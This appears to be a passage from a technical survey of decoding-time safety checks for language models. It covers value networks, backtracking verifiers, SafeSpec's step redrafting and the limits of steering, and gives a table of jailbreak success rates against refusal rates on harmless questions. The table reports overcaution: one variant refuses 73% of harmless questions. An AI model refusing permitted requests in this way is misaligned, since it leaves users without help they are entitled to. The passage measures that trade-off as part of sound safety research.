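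Einbinder's value network needs little computation because it reuses activations that the generator has already computed. Most of the method's extra computation comes from drawing replacement tokens. With K = 40, the system generated 69 tokens per second at the mildest setting and 45 at the strictest.

### Going back a step

A check may detect a problem only after the text has gone wrong. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a value function that lags one token behind. It can't help choose the next token, but it shows whether the previous one was a mistake, so a system that can delete text could still use it.

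They also show how small errors add up. Suppose a generator chooses among the letters a, b and c, any text without a c is acceptable, and the value function rates text ending in a 10% too high. A system that samples tokens in proportion to probability times value will write a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. After 10,000 letters, the number of a's is almost five standard deviations too high. The text is still acceptable but no longer resembles what the generator would have written. Their remedy is to randomly add a token or remove the last one, with probabilities that depend on the values. They prove that, for a broad class of errors, the results do not get worse as the text gets longer.

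A threshold is less sensitive to this kind of error, because an error matters only if it moves a value across the threshold. When Einbinder and colleagues added random noise with twice the standard deviation of the values, safety fell from 93.5% to 87.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF and did not fall on HH-RLHF.

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies checking and backtracking to models that reason in steps. A small model drafts each step, and a large one scores it for quality and safety. If a step looks unsafe, the system deletes it, inserts a reminder to consider whether the text is harmful and to refuse if so, and draws 20 new versions. It keeps the one with the highest safety score. Xu and colleagues use the same formula as for whole responses to calculate the chance that at least one version is safe.

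The table shows what each part contributed for Qwen3-32B, averaged over seven kinds of attack. The last column is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the system refused.

| Version | Attack succeeded | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65% | 1% |
| 20 new versions, no reminder | 44% | 6% |
| Reminder, one new version | 27% | 8% |
| Reminder and 20 new versions | 7% | 10% |
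| Refuse as soon as a step looks unsafe | 1% | 73% |

Changing what the model was likely to write helped more than extra draws alone, as expected if p was very small after a successful attack. The last row shows how often the safety check raised false alarms. When the model got a second chance, it still answered most harmless questions. But the reminder tells the model to refuse harmful requests, so the drop in successful attacks probably comes largely from refusals.

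### What steering can reach

A non-local check can do more when it guides generation than when it ranks finished responses, because each decision changes which text the model produces next. If the values were exact, this approach could find an acceptable response even when p is very small. Rohatgi and colleagues show that sampling each token in proportion to its probability times its exact value produces acceptable responses in the same proportions as the generator would. In Botta's example, this sampling finds a one-in-a-million string after about 40 draws.

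The published tests do not show whether steering exceeds the oracle ceiling in practice. Einbinder and colleagues compare their method only with other token-by-token methods, and the best-of-n baseline in the Saffron experiments used Llama Guard instead of a perfect judge. A fair test would compare the steered responses with the oracle score of whole responses drawn using the same total compute, with human labels for both.

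Value estimates are also likely to be least accurate for prompts with very few safe responses, where steering would help most. A value network learns from sampled responses, and a sample of 16 or 24 for such a prompt will often contain no safe ones, so the network has to generalize from safe responses to other prompts.

Even exact values don't help with a true blind spot, because the value is zero after every token the model could write. Value-filtered decoding would use its fallback at each step and still end with an unsafe response. Saffron-1 can reach even fewer responses because it excludes improbable tokens and tokens missing from its training data. Qiu and colleagues say the missing tokens include non-English ones. The search can't find a safe answer that depends on an excluded token, even if the generator could have written it.
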